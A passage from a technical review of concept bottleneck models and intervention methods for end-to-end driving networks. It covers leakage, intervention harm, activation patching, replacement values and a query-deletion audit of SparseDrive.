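I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

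The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The right-hand side is what the true value of concept i adds to the other true concepts. The left-hand side is what the correctable part adds to everything else the predictor receives. If the residual already contains the concept, the left-hand side is too small.

In the brake-light example, a model can satisfy sufficiency but fail localisation. This happens if it has a number for "vehicle ahead" and an unlabelled number that is 1 exactly when there is a vehicle ahead with its brake lights on. The unlabelled number supplies the missing 0.5 bits, so the model satisfies sufficiency. But that number alone determines whether to brake, so "vehicle ahead" adds 0 bits instead of the 0.31 bits that localisation requires. A predictor could ignore "vehicle ahead" and still brake correctly every time, in which case correcting that concept would not affect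 braking.

To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

The notation C := c means that training replaces every predicted concept with its true value, leaves the residuals as they are, and runs the predictor. L_int is the error in the resulting answer. Minimizing L_int trains the model to answer well after a person has corrected every concept.

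The connection with sufficiency takes one line of algebra. If the predictor is flexible enough and L_Y is the usual classification loss, the lowest achievable value of L_int is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data fix H(Y|C), so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the information about Y that the residuals add to the true concepts. In the brake-light example, H(Y|C) is 0.5 bits, and a residual that records the brake lights reduces the loss to zero.

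The proof assumes localisation without establishing it. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation tends to follow anyway, because training favours simple solutions. Once the true concept is available in a known place, using it there is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. To support this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with L_int and no other concept loss, overwriting 22 of its internal numbers with true concept values during training. Correcting those numbers then improved the network's answers. The numbers had also come to track the concepts moderately well, scoring 80.8% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking.

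### Bird species from 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea by keeping only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and comparing two models. The strict model was an independently trained concept bottleneck, and the leaky one was a hybrid trained with L_int that had a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers. Before any corrections, the leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds and the strict model 47.6%. They predicted the concepts about equally well (93.7% and 93.9% on the same ranking scale). Correcting concepts improved the leaky model's answers.

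The difference of almost 26 points reflects wrong concept predictions as well as missing concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that, on a 22-concept bird task built in the same way, a linear classifier given the true concept values identified 84.9% of the birds, while a model with hard predicted concepts identified 47.9%. Most of the second model's mistakes therefore came from wrong concept predictions, which a side channel can also help to overcome. An animal task with 9 of 85 concepts gives clearer evidence of missing information. The true concept values gave 76.2% accuracy, while models with additional unlabelled information reached about 92%.

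Espinosa Zarlenga also examined whether the leaky bird model still used its concepts, by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights in the final linear layer for each species. The leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of the five on average, almost as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.0. This is good evidence that the leaky model used the concepts much as a strict model does, but it does not show that the side channel had little influence, because five hundred small weights can together affect an answer more than five large ones. Replacing the side channel's content, as in Debot and Marra's test, would measure that influence more directly.

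Galliamov and colleagues improved accuracy by removing leaked information. On aPY, a collection of pictures of objects and animals, their information penalty raised a jointly trained model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, compared with 86.6% for a network without concepts. On a separate collection of animal pictures, the penalty improved some models and made others slightly worse. A strict bottleneck can therefore lose very little accuracy when the concepts cover the task well, but a penalty cannot add information that the concepts leave out.

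### Correct concepts and worse answers

Sufficiency and localisation describe the information in the representations, not how the predictor responds when a person changes one of them. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that the conditions alone do not make a model correctable. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga among them, proved how badly such a model can fail. They measure intervention harm as

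η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average error after correcting the set of concepts S, and R_∅ is the average error with no corrections. A positive value means that true information made the model worse.

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision. The proof uses an example with one labelled concept C and one unlabelled factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder predicts C wrongly with a small probability p. The side channel Z stores whether U differs from the predicted concept, rather than U itself, so the predictor recovers U by combining Z with the predicted concept.

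Suppose that b = 10 and p = 0.01, and that C is 1 and U is 0, so the correct output is 1. The encoder wrongly predicts 0 for C. The side channel is then 0, because U equals the predicted concept. The predictor correctly decodes U as 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. If a person now corrects the concept to 1 but leaves the side channel at 0, the predictor sets U equal to the corrected concept. It therefore decodes U as 1 and outputs 11, which raises the error to 10.

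Over all cases, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. The residual falls short of full sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of a possible 1 bit. Making encoder errors rarer shrinks that shortfall, and increasing b can make the harm arbitrarily large.

The example is artificial, and the harm is unbounded only because the answers can be arbitrarily far apart. If the error were the share of wrong classifications, it could not exceed 100%. Training with L_int would also penalize this predictor, since its loss after correction is a hundred times its loss before. The theorem shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it does not count against the training method. Still, the mechanism is plausible in ordinary networks. A predictor trained on predicted concepts and residuals together can learn to use each in a way that depends on the other, and a correction changes only the concepts.

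### Correcting one concept at a time

L_int trains the model for the case in which a person has corrected every concept, but real users will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on the bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts chosen from the full list of 312. For each set, they trained hybrid models with and without L_int, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders.

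Correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss with L_int but increased it by 0.0198 without L_int. Even with L_int, the loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of the sequences. Corrections tended to do more harm in models with less complete concept sets.

Verghese and colleagues then added a loss that penalises each harmful step:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)

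ℓ_S is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and ℓ_{S∪{i}} is the loss after correcting concept i as well. A correction adds no penalty if it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Training uses random steps from all stages of correction, because 50 concepts have far too many combinations to try them all. The penalty updates the residual and the predictor but not the concept predictions, because training might otherwise distort those predictions in ways that make corrections look harmless.

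Adding L_mono reduced the share of sequences with a harmful state from 91.2% to 51.4%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. Concept predictions were slightly less accurate than in models trained without either extra loss.

The 91.2% figure makes the average damage sound worse than it was, because a sequence counts as harmful if the average loss over the test images rises at all. The largest rise along a sequence averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both losses. But an average over many images can hide a few for which a correction did serious damage, and for a car those few cases could matter more than the average. Neither percentage shows how often a single correction ruins a single answer.

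### A missed car

Suppose a network like UniAD fails to detect a car stopped ahead. An engineer corrects an object query so that its head produces the right box, but leaves the BEV features unchanged, so they still represent that stretch of road as empty. How to make such a correction properly is a separate problem. The argument below is inferred from the results above and is not an experimental finding.

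Leakage might be benign if engineers trained the planner to drive well with corrected queries. The planner might then learn to use the query to determine whether the car is present, and the BEV features to detect what the boxes omit, such as a wet surface or debris at the roadside. If so, it would brake for the car in the corrected query and still benefit from the extra information. A planner that received only boxes might brake too, but it would have no information about the debris.

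Localisation is hard to achieve with this interface, though, because the network computes its object queries largely from the BEV grid. A query that depended on the grid alone would add no information if the planner already had the whole grid, so the left-hand side of the localisation condition would be zero. UniAD's queries also carry information from earlier frames, so they may add a little. Training would still have done little to make the planner rely on a query over the grid.

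The correction might therefore have no effect on the planner's output. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that correcting concepts barely changed the answers of a model that had 500 residual numbers and was trained without L_int. UniAD's grid contains far more numbers than that. The final adjustment of the path might not help either, because UniAD's predicted occupancy also depends on the grid cells. If the cells are unchanged, the predicted occupancy might not include the corrected car, and the optimiser would not move the path away from it.

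The theorem suggests a worse possibility. In normal driving, when a query represents a stopped car, the BEV features also show one. The planner may have learned to interpret the two together, for instance by treating a detected vehicle with clear road around it as one that is moving away. If the query is corrected to represent a stopped car but the BEV features still show an empty road, the planner would then follow the car as if it were moving.

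Correcting only some of a network's errors can cause harm even without leakage. Suppose the network has missed two cars, one stopped 50 metres ahead and one alongside in the left lane. At 10 metres per second, a three-second plan straight ahead covers 30 metres and hits neither. If an engineer adds only the car ahead to the planner's input, the planner may move left to pass it and hit the other. A planner that received only boxes could make the same mistake, so a strict bottleneck would not prevent it.

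One remedy would be to update the BEV features whenever someone corrects a query. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* updates its residual this way, using a table of how every pair of variables tends to vary together. A full table for the ten million numbers in UniAD's grid would have about 100 trillion entries, so a driving network would need a much more compact description of which features belong to which object.

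How much these failures matter depends on who makes the correction. A radiologist has time to check a bone spur, but a passenger cannot edit a query in the second before a crash. On the road, unlabelled information may be more valuable than correctability, because the BEV features may contain evidence of a car that the detector missed. Corrections are more useful in the laboratory, where an engineer can use them to learn what the plan depends on, but the BEV features make the results harder to interpret. If the engineer adds the missing car to the query and the path stays the same, the planner may be ignoring stopped cars or relying on BEV features that still show an empty road.

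## What counts as an intervention on an intermediate output

An intervention sets an intermediate representation to a chosen value and recomputes everything after it. If z is the representation under test and u is everything else the planner receives, the plan is f(z, u). The intervention replaces z with z′ and leaves u as it was, so its effect on the plan is

Δ = f(z′, u) − f(z, u)

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm in the same way, with the concepts changed and the unlabelled residual kept at its original value. To interpret a driving experiment, a reader therefore needs to know which vector the researchers changed, what they replaced it with and which later stages they ran again. VAD, for example, updates each object query after computing the object's box. An edit made before the update can spread to other objects' queries, while an edit made afterwards reaches only the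 planner.

Much of the method comes from research on language models, where copying an internal vector from one run into another is called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it with three runs. In the first two, the network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it runs on the Colosseum prompt again with one internal vector copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied vector was enough to produce that answer in the new context. A driving version could use two recordings of the same road, one with a stopped car ahead and one without.

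### Four operations

Researchers can edit the decoded box, delete or replace the query, shift the query along a direction found by a probe, or change the scene and rerun the whole network. The same result means something different in each case.

| Operation | If the plan changes | If the plan stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the decoded box | The planner, or a later step that adjusts the path, uses the displayed numbers | The network does not use those numbers for planning, or they made no difference in this scene |
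| Delete or replace the query | The planner uses something in the vector, or reacts to the replacement value | The vector made no difference in this scene, or another route supplied the same information |
| Shift the query along a probe's direction | The planner responds to a direction that the probe associates with the property | The planner does not use that direction, the shift was too small, or another route outweighed it |
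| Change the scene and rerun everything | The plan depends on the changed object through at least one route | The planner ignores the object, or the same path suits both scenes |

The network's architecture alone determines the result of some box edits. PARA-Drive's planner does not receive the boxes, so moving a displayed car cannot change the path, and the edit provides no evidence about whether the planner gets the car's position from the BEV features. Likewise, editing a box that VAD has already decoded for the screen does not test the query it was decoded from. SparseDrive's planner receives both a box and a vector for each object. If an engineer moves only the box, the vector still describes the old position, and an unchanged path may mean that the planner gave more weight to the vector.

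Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, delete queries from SparseDrive. They run the image network, the detector and the map stage once, set one object's vector to zero, and rerun only the planning stage. Their measure of reliance on object i is

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖

where Q is the set of queries, e is the state of the car itself, and the bars denote the size of the difference between the two paths. A large rᵢ shows that the vector mattered in that scene, but not which of its contents mattered. If the query for a parked van also contains information about the pedestrian beside it, deleting the query removes both.

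A shift changes a query without deleting it. A linear probe computes a score w·z, where w is a fixed list of weights. Adding α copies of w to the query gives

z′ = z + αw

and raises the score by α‖w‖², so α sets the dose. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, use this method on networks that receive vehicle positions and a map instead of camera images. Their probe predicts which cell of an 8 by 8 grid another vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. They choose a cell and add the probe's direction for that cell to the vehicle's vector. *Words in Motion* (2024) describes another way to find a direction in networks that forecast traffic, using pairs of opposites such as low and high speed.

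A probe may find a direction that the planner does not use. The choice of outcome also matters. Jeon and colleagues use another probe to decode the car's planned positions from a later layer, so they measure changes in the decoded plan, not in how the car drives. One cannot assume that the driving changes too, because effects do not always carry through a causal chain, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains. A vehicle's vector may affect a later layer, and that layer may affect the path, without the vector affecting the path.

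Jeon and colleagues also remove vehicles from the scene at random and rerun the simulation. The network recomputes every vector from the new scene, so the query and the BEV features stay consistent. The test shows whether the plan depends on the other vehicles, but not through which representation. For example, removing a car could both delete the box PARA-Drive predicts for it and change the path PARA-Drive plans, even though the path does not depend on the box. With camera images, removing a car also means filling in whatever was behind it, and the planner may react to flaws in the filled area.

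### Retraining and attention weights

Retraining a network without one of its auxiliary tasks changes every weight, so it compares two networks rather than intervening on an intermediate output of one. PARA-Drive, for example, planned worse when Weng and colleagues trained it without occupancy, even though its finished planner does not use the occupancy grid. The result shows that occupancy labels help the network learn useful features, but a drop like this is not evidence that a planner uses the output that was removed.

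Reading attention weights isn't an intervention, because it changes nothing in the network. A vector's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by its value, and later layers may cancel it. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Attention weights are still useful for deciding what to edit. Hu and colleagues found that UniAD's planner attended strongly to cars its tracker had missed, so the BEV features around those cars would be good candidates for deletion.

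### Many vectors decode to the same box

An engineer might want to know what the planner would do if the car ahead were five metres closer. The engineer can easily edit the box, because one of its numbers is the distance. To edit the query instead, the engineer has to find a vector that decodes to a box five metres closer, and there are many of them. A box has about ten numbers and a query has 256. If the head were a single linear layer, the engineer could change the query in at least 246 independent directions without altering the box. Real heads have several layers, but they also reduce hundreds of numbers to about ten.

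A two-number example shows why the choice matters. Let the query be (z₁, z₂), let the head compute the distance as z₁ + z₂, and let the planner brake when z₁ is below 8. Suppose the query is (10, 7), which the head decodes as 17 metres, and the engineer wants to change the distance to 12 metres.

| Edited query | Decoded distance | Size of the edit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | 12 m | 5.0 | Brakes |
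| (10, 2) | 12 m | 5.0 | Continues |
| (7.5, 4.5) | 12 m | 3.5 | Brakes |

All three edits produce the same display, but (10, 2) leaves the planner's decision unchanged. An engineer who tried only that edit might conclude that the planner ignores distance.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the vector closest to the original. They train a probe q on the network's vectors, then look for the z′ that minimises

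λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

c′ is the concept value the user wants, L_C penalises a vector if the probe's output for it differs from c′, d is the distance from the original vector, and λ sets the balance between L_C and d. In the example, a large λ would give a vector very close to (7.5, 4.5). The result depends on how d measures distance and on the form of the probe. Laguna and colleagues mainly use straight-line distance, but also try a distance based on the angle between vectors.

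The closest vector may not be one that the network would produce. If z₂ were always 7 for this type of car, only (5, 7) would be realistic. Almudévar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how concept models learn: they are trained to predict a concept from its vector, but training does not define which vector should go with a given concept value. Running the head's formula backwards does not solve this, because the formula does not account for which vectors are common in practice.

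The engineer could instead copy the query from a frame where the same car was five metres closer. This gives a realistic vector, but the car's speed and surroundings may have changed between the frames.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two checks that use a separate probe. An edit is complete if the separate probe reads the intended value, and selective if its readings of other properties stay the same. After the distance edit, the probe's output should place the car five metres closer, with the same speed and class as before. These checks cover only labelled properties, so an edit could pass both and still alter unlabelled information that the planner uses.

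### Redundant routes

Deleting a query may leave the path unchanged because the planner gets the same information from somewhere else. For example, if a planner brakes when either the query or the BEV features indicate a car ahead, it will still brake without the query as long as the BEV features indicate the car.

| Query | BEV features | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | Brake |
| Deleted | Car | Brake |
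| Car | Deleted | Brake |
| Deleted | Deleted | Continue |

If a planner brakes when a car appears in either of two representations, researchers who delete one representation at a time will measure no reliance on either. The planner no longer brakes when both are deleted, so together they determine the plan. An experiment that starts from an empty road would give a different impression, because adding a car to either representation alone makes the planner brake.

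Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this arrangement to an OR gate, whose output is on when either input is on. An AND gate, by contrast, needs both inputs on, so deleting either one changes the output, but adding one alone does nothing. Deletion tests whether a representation is necessary in that scene, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. Mueller recommends doing both. If a planner brakes only when the query and the BEV features agree, adding a missed car to the query would have no effect, even though the planner uses queries.

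Redundancy can also be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which other parts of the network made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled part, so deleting that part would reveal only about 30% of its normal contribution. Mueller notes that exact redundancy, in which several active parts each have the full effect, had not yet been found in large language models. The parts' contributions usually add up, so deleting one has a measurable effect. Deletion may therefore underestimate the network's reliance on a part more often than it misses that reliance completely.

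A single vector may even contain several copies of the same information. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found that language models encode grammatical information redundantly. A probe may learn to read only one copy, so an edit based on that probe leaves the others in place. The remedy was to hide random parts of the vector while training the probe, which forces it to use all the copies. Edits made with these probes typically had larger effects on the models' output.

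In UniAD, a thorough deletion would have to cover the car's query and the BEV cells around the car. Those cells also describe the road, so deleting them removes road information too. Trying every combination of representations is impossible in practice, since 50 queries alone have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Tracing the network's wiring helps narrow the search to routes that could carry the same information.

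### Choosing a replacement value

Deleting a vector means replacing it with something else, usually zeros, an average vector or a vector from another scene. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of the replacement: deletion, which removes information that the network needed, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. A researcher measuring how much the network relies on the vector wants only the effect of deletion.

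*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special meaning in most networks. If an engineer sets an object query to zero, the head will still decode it into some box, and the planner may react to it as an object. Zeroing a query and removing it from the list both delete it, but they can lead to different paths when the planner uses attention. Suppose the planner attends to three queries with matching scores of 2, 0 and 0, which gives them weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If zeroing the first query brings its score to 0, each query gets a third of the weight, so a third of the attention goes to an empty vector. Removing the first query would instead give the other two half each.

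An average vector may be just as unnatural. If two numbers encode a car's heading as a point on a circle, the average over cars facing in all directions is the centre of the circle, which corresponds to no heading. A vector swapped in from another scene is realistic on its own but may contradict the rest of the input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that averages and swapped vectors remove only information that varies across the reference data. If every reference query represents a moving vehicle, the replacement will still indicate a moving vehicle.

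Li and Janson propose using the constant vector that changes the network's output least on average. They prove that no other replacement chosen without regard to the input can have a smaller average effect. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that end in one of two names. For the median component, the best constant had 11% of the effect of zeros, 18% of the effect of swapped vectors and 33% of the effect of averages. They attribute the other replacements' extra effect to spoofing. The ratios might be quite different in a driving network, but an estimate of reliance based on zeros alone could be several times too high.

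Shifts and partial swaps can also create unnatural vectors. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural vectors have two numbers and lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is √2 × r from the centre. They also tested three common editing methods on language models, and all three moved the vectors away from the natural range.

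Leaving that range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if the edited vector activates a part of the network that is inactive in normal use. A planner might brake after a large shift towards "closer" because the vector is so unusual, and the experimenter would take this as confirmation that the planner responds to distance. Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, which have no effect in the cases tested but could alter behaviour in others.

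*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying language models, can flag such edits. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of natural vectors, then calculates how far an edited vector a is from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, it flags vectors with D above 2. That threshold would be too low for driving queries. For normally distributed vectors of 256 numbers, D is typically about 16, so nearly every unedited query would exceed 2. An engineer would need to set the threshold from the distances found among unedited queries.

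### Memory from earlier frames

A planner with memory can retain information about a car after an engineer deletes the car from the current frame. SparseDrive and UniAD both carry vectors over from earlier frames, so the planned path may stay the same after a one-frame deletion because of those vectors.

Guo and colleagues clear the planning stage's memory before each frame. This isolates the current queries and makes the test repeatable, but the planner works without the history it would have on the road. Their results therefore apply to single-frame planning. To test normal driving, an engineer could make the same edit over several frames and also remove the car from the stored vectors.

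If the planner has a memory of earlier frames, editing an object's position in one frame also changes its apparent speed. For example, if frames are half a second apart and the engineer moves a car five metres closer in one of them, the car appears to have approached 10 metres per second faster than it did. The planner might then brake because of the apparent speed rather than the distance. To avoid this, the edit has to start early enough for the memory to fill with consistent frames.

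### Designing a convincing test

A researcher should predict how the path will change before making the edit. The size of a change is not enough, since swerving towards a car and braking for it could both move the waypoints by two metres. Guo and colleagues' measure for this counts the share of cases in which

⟨a′ − a, Δ*⟩ > 0

where a and a′ are the paths before and after the edit and Δ* is the expected direction of change. The product is positive if the path moved at least partly in that direction. If the vehicle ahead brakes, for example, the waypoints should move back towards the car.

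The engineer should also test edits of several sizes in both directions. If a planner uses the distance to the car ahead, its planned speed should fall as the engineer reduces that distance from 30 metres to 25, 20 and 15, and rise as the engineer increases it. A response that appears only with the largest edit could be due to a vector unlike those the network normally produces.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* shows why such a test needs a random control.

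*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a language model towards or away from one type of story event, at six strengths. Compared with no steering, the effects were statistically clear in both directions only at strengths 16 and 32. But at those strengths, a shift in a random direction also made the event less frequent, by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points respectively. Compared with the random shift, steering towards the event still raised its frequency by 23.7 points at strength 16 and 33.9 at strength 32, and steering away lowered it by 17.8 and 24.9 points.

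A driving experiment should compare its edit with many random edits of the same size, not just one, because random edits vary widely in their effects. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a language model's vectors. With three directions kept, accuracy sometimes matched the full model's and was sometimes far lower.

Matched controls rule out other explanations. If deleting the query for the car ahead changes the path, the researcher should separately delete the query for a parked car that the detector found with similar confidence. If the researcher deletes ten queries at once, the control should be to delete ten random ones, as in Guo and colleagues' comparisons.

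A test must also be able to fail. Guo and colleagues describe a method that deletes every query for an object that their physical rules class as irrelevant. They test its stability by inserting a new irrelevant object and checking whether the path changes. Testing it by deleting irrelevant queries would not work, because the method has already deleted them and would score a perfect 1.00 whatever the planner relied on.

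*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends recording the results for both original inputs before copying any vectors between them, then repeating the experiment with other measures, replacement values and random seeds. Another simple check is to put the original vector back and rerun the planner. If the path changes, the experimental set-up is faulty.

### Correct and incorrect edits

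A correct edit replaces a wrong prediction with the true value, and an incorrect edit replaces a correct prediction with a false one. In driving, an engineer could move a misplaced car to its true position, which should make the path safer, or add a car to a clear lane, which should cause needless braking.

Correct and incorrect edits each compensate for a weakness of the other. If a detector already places 95 of 100 cars correctly, correct edits can change only five cases, so their average effect across all 100 will be small even if the planner relies on every box. Incorrect edits can test all 100, but almost any damage to a network makes its output worse, while an improvement after a correct edit is harder to explain as damage. In a similar pair of tests, Jeon and colleagues correct mistaken forecasts of other vehicles and alter forecasts so that a vehicle appears to enter the car's path.

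*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) reports both types of edit in three concept models that classify birds, animals and faces. The models were a standard concept bottleneck model, an embedding model, and LDCBM, a standard model with an added training term that encourages groups of internal features to respond together. On the birds, true concept values improved the embedding model less than the other two. When every concept was wrong, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the embedding model. Huang and colleagues conclude that LDCBM's answers probably depend more on the concept values and less on information that bypasses them.

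They link this to a score for how well each model organises the features behind its concepts. The evidence for that link is limited because each curve comes from a single training run. On the bird data, LDCBM also scored higher than the standard model (0.617 against 0.500), but its improvement when given true concept values came close to the standard model's without reaching it.

### Why responsiveness does not measure leakage

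Huang and colleagues describe their result as evidence of responsiveness, not a measurement of leakage. The two differ because leakage, in the form I(Y;Ĉ|C), depends on the representation, the true concept and the correct answer, but not on the planner f. If an engineer replaced a finished network's planner with one that ignored the queries, the plan would stop responding to query edits, but the queries would leak exactly as much as before. A strong response does not rule out leakage either, since the model in the brake-light example reacted to an overwritten score that had leaked half a bit.

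An experiment can test for leakage more directly by keeping the decoded box fixed and changing the rest of the query vector. An engineer could swap the queries of two parked cars that have the same decoded box but only one flashing indicator. If the planned path changes, and swaps between similar cars with their indicators off leave it unchanged, the planner is probably using information about the indicator that the box does not contain. The size of the change would still not give the leakage in bits, because how strongly a planner reacts to a detail may not match how much information that detail carries about the correct path.

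## Experiments that change queries or scenes and watch the plan

Guo and colleagues deleted object queries from SparseDrive, and Jeon and colleagues shifted the vectors for other vehicles in three driving policies that work without cameras. Other groups switched off whole inputs or erased objects from the scene. These groups found that such changes can alter the plan, but none changed the unlabelled part of a query while keeping its decoded box fixed, so their results are only indirect evidence about leakage.

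### Deleting object queries from SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues ran the public version of SparseDrive, with its weights unchanged, on 81 frames from a small subset of nuScenes. The planner receives up to 50 detected objects per frame. The team set one object's vector to zero, reran the planning stage, and repeated this for 4,016 objects, nearly all of those the planner received. They measured each object's influence as the change in the planned path relative to the original path, so an influence of 0.05 is a change of about 5%.

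They also gave each object a physics score, which estimates whether it could affect the car at all:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, and ω is a weight for the object's class, which is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. π measures how much the object overlaps the corridor that the car is about to drive through, either now or shortly afterwards if the object keeps its current velocity. τ measures urgency:

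τ = 1 − TTC / T_max, kept between 0 and 1

TTC is the time until the object and the car would collide, and T_max is the longest time that still counts as urgent. An object that is not on a collision course has an urgency of 0. Guo and colleagues treat objects with a ρ of at least 0.6 as relevant and those below 0.2 as irrelevant. With a class weight of 1, a car directly ahead detected with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9, and a parked car well to the side would score 0.

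Deleting a relevant object changed the path by 0.046 on average, while deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. This is good evidence that SparseDrive's planner uses the object vectors and generally relies more on those for objects in the car's way. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average. Guo and colleagues conclude that in some frames the planner relies as heavily on an irrelevant object as on a relevant one.

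That conclusion rests on comparing a maximum with an average. Each frame had roughly 40 irrelevant objects and, on average, less than one relevant object. The largest of 40 values will usually be far above their mean, even if each deletion only disturbs the planner at random. It would be fairer to use the most influential relevant object in each frame, or to measure how much a random disturbance of the same size moves the path.

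To pick out suspicious queries, Guo and colleagues combine influence with the physics score:

suspicion = Ĩ · (1 − ρ)

Ĩ is the object's influence divided by the largest influence in the frame. The method flags an object if its suspicion exceeds 0.5, unless its ρ is at least 0.6. The full formula also has a factor for influence that varies with weather or road type, but this factor cannot be estimated from single frames. On SparseDrive, the method flagged 1.63 objects per frame.

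Because Ĩ is relative, some object in every frame has an Ĩ of 1. On a quiet road where no object affects the plan much, the method can flag a parked car whose deletion barely moves the path. It can also flag a real hazard that the detector finds with low confidence. Suppose the detector finds a car directly ahead with a confidence of only 0.4. With a class weight of 1, the car's ρ is at most 0.4. If the plan depends on this car more than on any other object, its suspicion is at least 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6, and the method flags it. Guo and colleagues say the method never removes a physically plausible object, but this holds only for objects that the detector finds with enough confidence.

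Zeroing the vectors may also have inflated the measured influences, as it did in Li and Janson's language-model experiments. However, if an object's box stayed in place when its vector was zeroed, the planner still had the object's position, and the test would underestimate how much the planner relies on the object as a whole.

Guo and colleagues also cleared the planner's memory before every frame. On the road, stored vectors from earlier frames might restore some of the information lost when a query is deleted, so a single query could have less influence than it did in this test.

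### A stability test passed by construction

Guo and colleagues next deleted all the flagged queries together and checked whether the planner became more stable. Their original test deletes every object with a low ρ and measures how little the path changes, with a score of 1 meaning no change. They found that a method that has already deleted those objects always scores 1.

They replaced this test with one that inserts a new irrelevant object, and compared the two tests on a synthetic benchmark of 400 scenes. The benchmark's planner is a simple program that brakes for hazards and has two deliberate faults. It brakes for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards when it is sunny.

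| Queries deleted before the test | Share of all queries | Original test | Insertion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Every object with a low ρ | 67% | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Objects flagged by influence and ρ together | 13% | 0.983 | 0.969 |

Deleting two thirds of the queries still gave the best result on the insertion test, although the planner had never relied on 72% of the deleted queries. A planner that ignored every object would be perfectly stable but would drive into the car ahead, so Guo and colleagues also check that the planner still responds to real hazards and that the method flags the right objects.

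In the second check, about 95% of the objects the method flagged were ones the planner wrongly braked for, and it found 89% of all such objects. When objects were flagged by influence alone, only 34% were correct, because real hazards are influential too. The benchmark contains no roadside object that gives the planner useful information about something else, so it cannot show how often the method would flag such an object by mistake.

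Real driving data has no labels for which objects are irrelevant, so Guo and colleagues had to evaluate SparseDrive with the original test. Deleting the flagged queries raised the score from 0.887 to 0.896. They describe this increase as an upper bound on the true effect. It is weak evidence that the planner became more robust.

The same deletion raised the average L2 error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0.00% to 0.08%. With only 81 frames, one or two waypoints could account for the collisions. Guo and colleagues argue that the small change in L2 shows that displacement error cannot reveal what a planner relies on. Earlier results with ego status support this view, but the deletion experiment adds little to them because it removed fewer than two of about 50 objects per frame. A small change would be unsurprising even if L2 could reveal what the planner relies on.

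Zeroing the flagged queries moved the planner's path slightly further from the human driver's. If those queries had only been making the planner needlessly cautious, the path should have moved closer or stayed about as close. Some flagged queries may have held useful information, or zeroing any queries may disturb the planner. Zeroing the same number of random queries would help separate these explanations. Guo and colleagues ran that control on the synthetic benchmark but not on SparseDrive.

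### When the box does not explain the influence

The audit measures an object's influence by deleting its vector, but it calculates the object's physical relevance from the decoded position, velocity, class and confidence. It therefore flags an object when the vector matters to the plan but the decoded values don't show why it should. Guo and colleagues call this spurious reliance, but the vector could equally hold useful information that is missing from the decoded box.

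Suppose a van is parked three metres to the side, and a pedestrian steps out from behind it, undetected. The van's vector contains some evidence of the pedestrian from the image, and the planner slows down because of it. The van is stationary and outside the corridor, so its ρ is 0. If its vector is the most influential in the frame, its suspicion is 1, the highest possible in a single frame. The audit would label a good reason to slow down as spurious, and deleting the vector could remove the planner's only evidence of the pedestrian.

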